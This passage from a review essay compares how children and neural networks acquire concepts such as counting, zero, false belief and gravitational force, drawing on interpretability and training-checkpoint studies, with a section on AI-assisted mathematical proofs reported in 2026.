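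In *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks*, Dulberg, Webb and Cohen (2021) gave neural networks a version of the give-a-number task. Each network received a row of 40 positions, some of which held an object, and had to pick out a certain number of objects one by one and then stop. It earned a reward for stopping at the right number. The networks had access to the number sequence up to 15 before they practised giving 1 to 10 objects, just as children learn the number list first.

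A network with a separate memory learned the first numbers slowly and the later ones quickly, much as children do. Across 30 trained copies, the switch from slow to fast learning came at the number 4.4 on average. The network could also give 11 to 15 objects fairly well, though it had not practised those numbers.

Webb and colleagues report that transformers, the design behind most language models, took roughly the same time to learn each number. But this result comes from only three of the 30 transformers, since the other 27 never learned to give ten objects reliably. All 30 also had a single layer, whereas language models have dozens.

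The memory network generalised because it had learned to stop when the count matched the request, a rule that does not depend on any particular number. Dulberg and colleagues also built a simpler network that received a direct measure of this match. It did even better on the unpractised numbers, but its learning showed no sudden jump. A network can therefore learn a general rule without a sudden transition, and the memory network's transition may only reflect the difficulty of learning to use its memory. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that children, too, may be learning a narrow procedure at this stage.

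Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested the step that bootstrapping depends on, from the number list to larger sets. They trained small transformers to count up to 50 identical symbols. In one condition, the networks also learned the list of numbers up to 100. These networks recited the list perfectly but got none of the counts from 51 to 100 right. A network can learn the list just by learning which number follows which, and this knowledge did not carry over to counting.

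The transformers did better when some training sequences started from a number other than 1, so that the networks used the higher number words without ever counting more than 50 symbols. One four-layer version then got 99% of the longer counts right, but failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. Older recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update an internal state at each step, generalised well with only one layer. The networks in these experiments had learned only to count, so the results cannot show whether a wider knowledge of language would have helped.

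### Training a network without zero

Zero came late in the history of number. The Babylonians used a symbol for an empty place, because 3,601 and 61 would otherwise have looked alike in their base-60 notation, but they did not treat the symbol as a number. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628 AD.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, put neural networks in a position rather like that of the Babylonians. The networks learned from 10,000 problems that involved adding and subtracting two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4+9−8+8=13. In these problems, 0 was never added, subtracted or the answer. The symbol appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20. The test was 1,000 problems that did use zero as a number, such as 3−3 and 4+9−5+0.

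The training problems do contain clues about what 0 means. A learner who knows that 7+3=10, 7+4=11 and 7+5=12 could work out that the symbol 0 comes just before 1, and then that adding 0 changes nothing.

Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether language would help, as Carey and Spelke think it helps children. They could not use an ordinary language model, because its training text mentions zero many times. Instead, they took a large collection of English text, rewrote numbers below one million in words, and then removed every document that still contained digits or mathematical symbols, apart from dates and times in common formats. About 45% of the documents remained. They trained a network with 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, on this text before training it on arithmetic. Before the arithmetic training, the network gave much lower probabilities to correct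 arithmetic problems than a network trained on an equal amount of unfiltered text, which suggests that the filter had worked.

The filter removed arithmetic written in symbols, but it probably left in ordinary English words for the idea of nothing, such as "none" and "zero", as well as sums worked out in words. The network may therefore have learned quite a lot about zero without learning the symbol.

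Even so, no network learned to use zero without seeing examples of it. Zeng and colleagues tested three versions of the 124-million-parameter network, one pretrained on filtered text, one pretrained on unfiltered text and one not pretrained, along with an 800,000-parameter network. They trained each five times. The networks became accurate on new problems without zero, but their accuracy on problems with zero showed no sign of improving.

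Two open models with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, did no better. They had already been trained on ordinary text, so Zeng and colleagues replaced all the digits and signs with new symbols, whose meanings the models had to learn from the problems. Zero must have appeared very often in that text, so the models probably failed because they did not connect the new symbol with what they had learned about zero. The smaller networks could have failed for the same reason, rather than because they lacked a concept of zero.

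The networks did much better once their training included problems involving zero. Zeng and colleagues mixed between 1 and 1,024 of these into the 10,000 training problems. With 64 of them, the network that had learned from filtered text got over 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%.

A network that had not first been trained on text consistently needed more examples to do as well as one that had. Zeng and colleagues estimated that language training reduced the number of examples needed for the same result by 48.5% on average (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%). At that rate, a result that took 64 examples after language training would have taken about 124 without it. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, the network trained on language had a lower R(c) and so possessed more of the concept from the beginning.

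Zeng and colleagues regard this as evidence that language can support the discovery of mathematical concepts. The reduction in examples needed is large and consistent, but it may not be specific to concepts. Networks with language training also had lower errors on the ordinary problems throughout training, so language may simply have given them a better start at arithmetic. Withholding the digit 5 instead, then adding examples of it, would help test this. If language training also halved the number of examples needed for 5, the effect would have little to do with what is new about zero.

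### Why zero and nine were both hard

Zeng and colleagues withheld each of the digits from 1 to 9 in turn, but did not add examples back. The network trained on the filtered text did best with digits in the middle of the range and worse towards both ends, and zero and nine were the hardest. When the researchers repeated the experiment in base 8, which uses the digits 0 to 7, zero and seven were the hardest.

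Interpolation, which means estimating a value from known values on either side, may explain this pattern. Suppose a network has never been trained to add 5. If it has learned that 3+4=7 and 3+6=9, and it represents 5 as something between 4 and 6, it can arrive at 8 for 3+5. Zero has no neighbour below it, so the network would have to work downwards from 3+2=5 and 3+1=4, and neural networks tend to be much worse at going beyond their training range. The same problem arises for 9, which has no neighbour above it.

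To check this, Zeng and colleagues counted how many other digits the network represented similarly to the missing one. Digits such as 4 and 5 had more of these near neighbours than 0 and 9. Zeng and colleagues treat this as initial evidence, since it is only a correlation and the digits also differ in other ways. The highest digit, for example, has a special role in carrying.

The networks also had difficulty with nine, which is good evidence that they were not failing because zero is a strange idea. A more direct test would include negative numbers in the problems, so that zero lay between −1 and 1. If interpolation is the explanation, zero should become about as easy as 5. But a network that succeeded this way would only have filled a gap in a series it already had, which is enrichment. For people who thought of a number as the answer to "how many things are there?", accepting zero arguably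 changed the concept of number itself.

These networks were small by current standards and had to answer immediately. Models are much better at arithmetic when they can write out intermediate steps, and a model that could do so might reason from 10, 11 and 12 to the meaning of 0. The failures are therefore only weak evidence of what the best current models could work out. Testing this would require training a large model on text without zero, much as other researchers have trained models on old astronomy.

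### Mathematics that AI proved in 2026

In June 2026, Zeng and colleagues doubted that high scores on mathematical benchmarks meant models were close to extending mathematics. Before the end of that year, AI had helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He worked it out with the company's model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

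Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* distinguishes two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have long had shortcuts for calculating the determinants of large tables. The new proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

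The models that produced these results had learned from a great deal of existing mathematics, including zero. Their proofs can therefore show that a model goes beyond what people had proved, but it could do so using only concepts people had already used. Mathematicians' assessments of whether the models went beyond those concepts vary from one result to another.

Some of the proofs mostly combined familiar ideas. An earlier one settled the cycle double cover conjecture, which is that loops can cover almost any network of points and lines so that each line lies on exactly two loops. Scientific American reported that the proof needed surprisingly few new ideas and made fuller use of methods people had already tried.

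Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford gave a similar assessment of OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. He says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many things "that people had toyed with" but had never managed to put together. But Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, said that a person who had done this would have received a Fields Medal immediately.

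In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. It used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, according to Quanta Magazine. In August, a research version of Claude made progress on a question about the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, also at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

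However, a new idea for a proof can simply be an original way to use familiar concepts. A link between distant branches of mathematics is closer to conceptual change if it leads mathematicians to treat two kinds of object as one, as children do with animals and plants, but borrowing a technique doesn't require that.

The Riemann proof is the most interesting case and the hardest to judge. In March, Terence Tao said in a remark quoted by Understanding AI that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Only the first clearly calls for new concepts. Keating's first impression was that the proof is completely different in character from the quasi-Riemann one. But in early December, experts were still trying to make sense of it, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

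Even if the proof contains a new concept, Claude may not have developed it alone. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University says Alpöge seems to have played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Alpöge himself said Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

The strongest claim about VP ≠ VNP comes from the Czech technology site Root.cz. Its article *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (generalised tables of numbers), and infers that AI is creating new general tools. The article names no mathematician who agrees. Varun Kanade of Oxford, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, thinks that the results may bring the more famous problem of P versus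 NP closer to a solution, but that this will probably require new approaches.

Checking the proofs in Lean cannot settle the matter. Lean reduces every definition to the same small set of basic terms, so a Lean proof never expresses anything new in Fodor's sense. It might in Rule and Piantadosi's sense, if it groups many steps under a new name and then uses that name to do things that would otherwise be unmanageable. Mathematicians could look for definitions that existing libraries lack and that large parts of the proof depend on. They could then test whether the model can use the same definitions on other problems.

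### Overriding a default and inventing a framework

Tom Zahavy argued in 2026 that language models cannot make "jumps" such as Einstein's move from Newton's theory of gravity to curved spacetime. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tried to make part of this claim testable by measuring whether a model can abandon the answer it would normally give when the rules of a problem exclude it.

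The simplest puzzle has three sets, A, B and C. A and C contain one element each, one arrow leads from A to B and another from B to C, and the model has to fill in B. The natural answer is to give B one element as well.

The puzzle then adds an operation on B, which may contain at most three elements. The operation must move at least one element, put everything back when applied twice, and leave in place the element that the arrow from A points to. One element no longer works, because nothing could move. Two don't work either, because one has to stay and the other has nothing to swap with. B must therefore have three elements, one that stays and two that swap.

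Shi and colleagues gave 14 models puzzles of this kind, many of them much larger. The models gave the natural answer only once in 13,300 answers to puzzles that excluded it. That figure alone is weak evidence of ability, because a model can avoid the natural answer and still be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B broke one of the rules in 2,385 of 2,416 answers.

Three commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, provide much better evidence because they had a default and replaced it with the right structure when necessary. On one set of puzzles, they gave the natural answer 106 times out of 108 when no rule excluded it, and the correct alternative 159 times out of 162 when one did. They also passed all 54 matched controls, in which the rules required the natural answer.

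This counts against the view that models can only repeat the most obvious continuation of their input. As Shi and colleagues point out, it does not show that models can invent a framework. The puzzle includes the rules and the form of the answer, so the model only has to find the one structure that fits. A program that tries every possibility can solve the smaller puzzles in about two seconds.

Zero illustrates the difference between overriding a default and inventing a concept. Overriding a default is like being told that there is a number that leaves any other number unchanged when you add it, and then working out how it works in subtraction. Inventing zero means recognising, without that hint, that the existing numbers are not enough.

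Shi and colleagues have worked out the mathematics for a harder test but have not yet given it to any model. A puzzle would first allow two solutions, and the model would choose one. A later rule would then exclude one of the two. If the model had chosen that one, it would have to give up a structure it had built itself, which is closer to what a child does in conceptual change than anything in the present puzzles.

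## False belief: following one ability through training

At around age four, children begin to predict what a person will do from what that person believes, even when they know the belief is false. Researchers have tracked this ability through the training of individual language models, which no one did in the studies of objects, conservation or zero.

The usual test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in the early 1980s. In the story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three-year-olds in the original sample chose the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of children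 aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

The younger children were not guessing. They systematically say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is.

Many psychologists treat success on the task as a sign that a child's theory of other minds has changed. On this view, a three-year-old explains behaviour by what people want and how things are, and does not yet understand that a belief can be false. Others think that younger children already understand this but fail because they must also follow a story, understand the question and hold back what they know about the chocolate. Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon argue that even children under two pass tests that don't depend on complex language, but Cecilia Heyes has questioned whether such tests measure an understanding of false belief.

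### A programming language without "thinks"

In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) try to state exactly what a child would gain from a change of theory. They compare a theory of mind to a small programming language built for one kind of job. Reasoning about a particular situation is then like writing a program in that language, and a change of theory is a change in the language itself.

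Chandra and colleagues use the example of memo, a real programming language that cognitive scientists use to model social reasoning. It has statements such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". "Knows" links a character directly to a fact in the program. "Thinks" is more complicated because it opens a separate space where the program can describe the world differently, as the character believes it to be. They remove "thinks" and a related statement, and call the result memo-junior.

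They apply both versions to another false-belief task. A child discovers that a sweet box contains a pencil and must say what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. A memo program can represent the friend as thinking that the box contains sweets, so it predicts that the friend will say "sweets". In memo-junior, the nearest available statement is that the friend knows what is in the box, so the program predicts "a pencil", the answer three-year-olds give.

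Memo-junior can still represent what people want. This fits an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik in which young children offered an adult broccoli after seeing her enjoy it, even though they preferred crackers. Children understand desires before beliefs, which is puzzling because both concern states of the world that may not be real. In memo, the program works out the possible futures from its own later steps, so "wants" does not require a separate description of the world.

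Every memo-junior program also runs in memo, so a learner who gains "thinks" does not have to give anything up. By Carey's standard, this change falls short of incommensurability because translation fails in only one direction. It is still more than enrichment, since no combination of the old statements can express a false belief.

Chandra and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that three-year-olds cannot represent false beliefs, without settling the dispute over whether this is true. A child who had the equivalent of "thinks" but could not hold back the true answer would also say "a pencil".

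Their account gives studies of language models a specific error to look for. A learner that has only the concept "knows" assumes every character knows the facts, so it should say that people will look where the object actually is. It would be right whenever a character's belief is true and wrong whenever the belief is false, whereas a confused learner would get about half of each kind right.

### Kosinski's successes and Ullman's altered stories

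In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. In the version published in 2024, which covered 11 models and included control trials, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski argued that psychologists had to accept either that such models had a theory of mind or that the tests did not measure one in people either.

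Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected this choice and rewrote some of the stories. In one of the originals, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of being what she believes is in the bag. The probability was still 95% when Ullman made the bag transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

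Kosinski replied, in a passage quoted by *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that Ullman had picked two of his 40 tasks and written eight stories in which the belief was true. Because the belief is true, the new stories work as matched controls: a model that always attributes a false belief will pass the originals and fail the altered versions. Ullman compares GPT-3.5 to a machine that answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly and then fails on 213 × 261. One would conclude that the machine had not learned to multiply, even if its average score was high.

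Some of these failures are not evidence that models lack a concept of belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees such a container recognises what is in it. People also do worse on altered stories, but their performance drops less than the models' did.

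*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Researchers who report successes and those who report failures can both be right about the same model, because the first group usually means that it gives the same answers as people, while the second usually means that it does not reach them in the same way.

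Hu and colleagues prefer the second meaning. They imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal sees its reflection and shows that it recognises itself by touching a dot on its own forehead. Nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for animals.

This answers Kosinski's dilemma well, but a model could have the concept of belief without using the method people use, and psychologists still disagree about what that method is.

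Hu and colleagues also describe how a test can mislead in either direction. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. Developers may train a commercial model on the stories it failed, which raises its score without changing its method. Written stories can also give unintended hints. Mentioning that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag may suggest that she has to rely on the label, although these facts would be too obvious to notice if someone acted out the scene.

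Higher scores alone have therefore not resolved the dispute. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 matched adults on questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes a third person knows. This result counts against the view that models can handle only the simplest stories, but it comes from a finished commercial model whose training data are secret.

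### The same 192 stories at every stage of training

Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models, which do not change after release. Some developers also publish checkpoints from training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses these to see when the ability appears.

The test uses 192 short passages that Trott and others wrote in 2023. In one, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. David either watches her move it or is out buying snacks. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence about David, and the model is correct if it gives a higher probability to the place where David should think the wine is than to the other place.

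There are 12 such stories, each with 16 versions. The versions differ in whether David saw the move, which place the text mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence is explicit ("David thinks the wine is in the") or implicit ("David goes to get the wine from the"). Because the order of the places varies, a model cannot succeed by always choosing the place mentioned last.

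Rivière and colleagues compared two families of models, Olmo2 from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The Olmo2 models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the first stage of their training used about 4 to 5 trillion pieces of text. The largest Pythia model had 12 billion parameters but was trained on only 299 billion pieces.

Neither size nor data was enough on its own. The Pythia models stayed around chance at every size, and so did the smallest Olmo2 model despite its 4 trillion pieces of training text. Only the two larger Olmo2 models improved clearly, towards the end of this first stage. The two families differ in more than the amount of text, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. But the larger Olmo2 models also improved as they trained on more text, which makes it more convincing that the amount matters.

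It is less certain how late in training the improvement came. Rivière and colleagues tested checkpoints at increasing intervals, so the last few span a large part of training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran a concurrent study on the same passages with 50 evenly spaced checkpoints. They found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo2 model needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance. That is less than a tenth of its training, but about as much text as the Pythia models saw in total. It is also very late in absolute terms, because people learn to reason about beliefs from a tiny fraction of that much text.

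Rivière and colleagues write in their main text that the 13-billion-parameter model was systematically below chance on false beliefs with the implicit wording, but in a chart caption they describe a sudden rise on these passages. The two descriptions seem to conflict because the main text relies on averages over the whole of pretraining, while the caption refers to its end. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures for the final checkpoint agree with the caption.

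| Passages | Average over pretraining | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 68% | 94% |
| False belief, "goes to get" | 30% | 54% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 50% | 19% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 78% | 90% |

With "thinks", the model mostly named the original place, whatever David had seen. That wording produced its best results on false beliefs, but at the end of training the model was right only 19% of the time when the belief was true.

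A better measure is how much the model's answer depended on what David saw. The next table shows the share of answers in which four sizes of Olmo2 named the original place, converted from Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures. A model that understood every story would score 100% in the third column, 0% in the fourth and 100 points in the last.

| Parameters | Wording | Belief false | Belief true | Difference |
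|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | "goes to get" | 25% | 23% | 2 points |
| 1 billion | "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 points |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 points |

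With the implicit wording, the 13-billion-parameter model's answers depended far more on what David had seen than they did with "thinks", even though it got only 54% right on false beliefs, which looks like guessing. Adults were right about 83% of the time on these passages, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 65 points in their answers depending on what David had seen.

The same calculation helps explain the sudden rise. Averaged over pretraining, the difference for the 13-billion-parameter model was about 8 points with the implicit wording and 18 with "thinks". By the end it had risen to 44 with the implicit wording but had not grown with "thinks". The two studies calculate the probabilities slightly differently, which could explain a small gap but not a change from 8 to 44. With the implicit wording, the model did become more sensitive to what David knew, while with "thinks" it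 mainly became more inclined to name the original place.

### The errors of a three-year-old

With the implicit wording, the 7-billion-parameter model named the object's real location in all 48 passages with a true belief and in 46 of the 48 with a false one. This pattern matches memo-junior's prediction and is very different from guessing. The 13-billion-parameter model tended to do the same for most of its training, but it later stopped making many of the false-belief errors.

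This result comes closer than any other so far to showing an earlier theory being replaced by a later one inside a single language model. It partly meets the criterion of errors that fit an earlier theory, but there is a simpler explanation. A network that continues a story about fetching wine may just name the place where the wine is, without any idea of what people know. The answers also depended too much on the wording. When the final sentence used "thinks", the 7-billion-parameter model named the original place in over half of the false-belief passages, whereas a child without a concept of false belief should still name the real location.

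### What "thinks" tells a reader

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on the same passages. Fourteen responded reliably to what the character had seen, and the best models were right 74.5% of the time. The word "thinks" also tended to bias larger models more.

Trott and colleagues then re-examined the answers of 613 people and found the same bias, with a size near the middle of the models' range. But what the character had seen affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

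The likely reason is that speakers choose between "thinks" and "knows". Someone who is sure that the wine is in the fridge and that David is aware of it would normally say "David knows", because "David thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. Memo similarly uses "knows" for the many ordinary cases and "thinks" for those where a belief may differ from the facts. The models' bias therefore comes from a feature of English that they apply too strongly. This bias is a surface regularity in this task because it can override what the story says David saw.

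Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a cause of the bias inside one model, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo2 trained to follow instructions. They measured how its internal activity differed between the two wordings in 11 of the stories, then added or subtracted this difference while the model read the twelfth. Adding it to a passage with the implicit wording made correct answers more common when the belief was false and less common when it was true. Subtracting it did the reverse. This meets the criterion of an internal representation that causes the answers, but the experiment isolated the effect of a word, which may be distinct from the model's grasp of belief.

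Later training did not remove the bias. Rivière and colleagues reported that, in the 13-billion-parameter model, training on example answers and ratings markedly improved false-belief answers with the implicit wording but hardly changed any answers with "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar benefit from instruction training across 17 models. But models with further training in step-by-step reasoning did worse on false beliefs with the implicit wording, and on true beliefs too. This would not have shown in an average, because they did better than untuned models overall.

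### Knowing where things are before knowing who knows it

A reader who cannot say where the wine is, or who moved it, can hardly work out what David believes about it. Rivière and colleagues therefore added four factual questions to each passage, making 768 new items: where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in its first location, and who moved it.

The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned the two locations and who moved the object before it learned to track beliefs, and it answered questions about those facts better than questions about beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that grammar came earlier still, within the first 25 billion pieces of text in the 7-billion-parameter model. This order meets the criterion that precursors appear first, at least for locations, and is the order expected in children. In the visual tests of core knowledge, by contrast,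 the supposedly basic abilities were often weaker. But questions about location are also easier, so the order does not show that the model used these facts to work out beliefs.

One result suggests that it often did not. The model could not identify who had put the object in its first place, and throughout training it tended to name the person who moved it later. Making the wording of the questions more alike did not help. Yet the model tracked the false beliefs of the character who first placed the object better than those of any other character. A person who knew that David would look for the wine in the garage would also know that he had put it there.

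The most revealing control was to ask about Marta instead of David. She moved the wine, so she always knows where it is. Ullman had tried something similar in 2023, but he included a confusing statement that neither character knew what had happened while they were away. The new passages avoid this problem.

With "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model wrongly favoured the place she had taken the wine from. It was more likely to make this mistake when David had been absent, although his absence cannot affect what she knows. The only other model to favour the wrong place was a Pythia network about a thousand times smaller. The larger model had therefore not reliably linked the false belief to the person who held it, and it fails the matched-controls criterion.

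None of this shows what the strongest current models would do. The largest network in either checkpoint study had 32 billion parameters, and developers of leading commercial models do not release checkpoints.

### Looking up what a character saw

A model that attaches beliefs to the right people needs a way to keep those beliefs apart. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism for this in three larger models trained to follow instructions. Most of the detail they published is about Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta.

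In the stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model should answer "coffee". If asked what Bob believes is in the cup, it should answer "unknown", unless the story says that Bob can see what Carla does.

As the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word for each drink, it also stores the marks of the character and container that go with that drink. To answer the question, it uses the marks of the character and container named there to find the matching drink's mark, such as "second", and then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

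To test this account, they ran the model on two stories and copied internal activity from the second run into the first. The second story had the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, and its correct answer was "tea", the first drink it mentioned. When they copied activity at the final position from a late layer, the model answered "tea" to the first story, because the copied activity stood for the word itself. When they copied it from somewhat earlier layers, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the first story but not the right answer to either story. At those layers the activity stood for "the first drink", and the model looked up that drink in the first story.

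A simple association between names and drinks would not predict the answer "beer", so this is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism. Similar experiments concerned what Bob can see. Replacing the activity at the sentence about visibility with activity from a story in which Bob could see Carla changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at this sentence alone or at the question alone was no longer enough, but replacing both worked. This is expected if the model places matching marks in both positions and later uses one to find the other.

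Of the research on false belief, these experiments best meet the criterion that an internal representation causes the answers. The mechanism also appeared in another collection of stories, which is some evidence that it transfers. The main experiments used only 80 examples for each comparison. The model had already answered all of them correctly, so the experiments explain only its successes.

The stories also require less than the task's name suggests. Bob does not know what is in Carla's cup, but he is not wrong about it, because nobody secretly changes a drink. A learner could answer by tracking who had access to which facts, which would require something like memo's "knows" but perhaps not its "thinks".

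Prakash and colleagues studied finished models, so they could not show whether the mechanism replaced an earlier one. Researchers could use the Olmo2 checkpoints to find out, by checking the 13-billion-parameter model for lookbacks as it reads about David and the wine, where his belief really is false. If the lookback for what David saw first appeared when the model stopped predicting that he would go to the fridge, a new mechanism would explain the new answers. If the lookback had been there long before, the model would more likely have learned to use an ability it already had, as some psychologists believe four-year-olds do.

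## Planetary motion: predicting orbits without the concept of force

A language model that tracks beliefs may have taken the concept of belief from the people who wrote its training text. The main networks that researchers have tested on planetary motion could not have taken the concept of force this way, because they learned from orbits instead of text. If one of them came to use the concept, it would have had to form it from the positions of planets. Other researchers have instead trained language models on writing from before Copernicus.

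### One orbit, two theories

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These two laws are enough to predict an orbit. An astronomer fits an ellipse to the positions already observed and continues along it at the right speed. The calculation uses lengths, angles and areas, but no forces or masses. (Kepler did suspect that the sun somehow drives the planets round, but his laws work without this idea.)

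Isaac Newton's theory predicts the same orbit using the force with which the sun and the planet attract each other, F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. From the planet's position and velocity, we can calculate this force, work out how it changes the planet's motion over a short time, and then repeat the calculation from the new position and velocity. The resulting path is Kepler's ellipse.

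Accurate predictions for a single planet therefore cannot show which theory a learner uses. Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa, quoted in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked in essentially the same way on that task, but that Newton's ideas could also generalise to new tasks. Newton's law of gravitation also applies to the path of a cannonball and to the tides.

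The step from Kepler to Newton, like the step from memo-junior to memo, is more than enrichment. Newton could derive Kepler's laws from his own, but no statement about ellipses can express the idea that the sun pulls on a planet.

### Accurate orbits and strange forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems to find out which theory a network would learn. Each system had one to ten planets moving under Newton's law. The researchers recorded the planets' positions every week for half the systems and every six months for the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so that a network could learn to predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

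The model became very good at predicting a planet's next position, even in solar systems it had never seen. Its mean squared error there was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position. Its R², the share of the variation in the true positions that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our solar system. They labelled 1% of the positions with the true force, and the network predicted the rest poorly. A very simple method succeeded with the same labels when it had the true masses, velocities and positions. It found the two labelled cases most similar to each new one and used their forces. The labels were therefore sufficient for a learner that already described the planets in Newton's terms.

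In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues had the network predict only the strength of the force. That strength depends on the planet's mass, which no learner could calculate from the orbit alone, because a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier star. The researchers therefore included two true force values from each test system in the training data, so that the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance.

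The researchers fed the network's answers into software that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of answers, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include distance. When the software received the simple method's answers instead, it found Newton's law every time.

The result is good evidence that the network had not learned to use Newton's law, but Vafa and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same network and the same set of test systems, and a network computes a single function once trained. The formulas probably differed because no short formula describes the network's answers.

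### Testing which states a network tells apart

A network might get forces wrong but still organise its knowledge of orbits around the right quantities. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test of inductive bias. They train copies of a network on many made-up tasks, each with only a few examples, and check whether its answers depend on the true state of the system, meaning everything about the present that affects what happens next.

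Vafa illustrates the idea with a frog that moves along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" at each move. The network receives only the calls, and the state is the pad where the frog ends up. For each task, the researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to every pad, show the network some sequences of calls with the number of the final pad, and ask it to predict the number for other sequences.

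Suppose the frog starts on pad 1, pad 2 has the number 1, and pad 3 has the number 0. The table shows how four learners might answer for the same four sequences.

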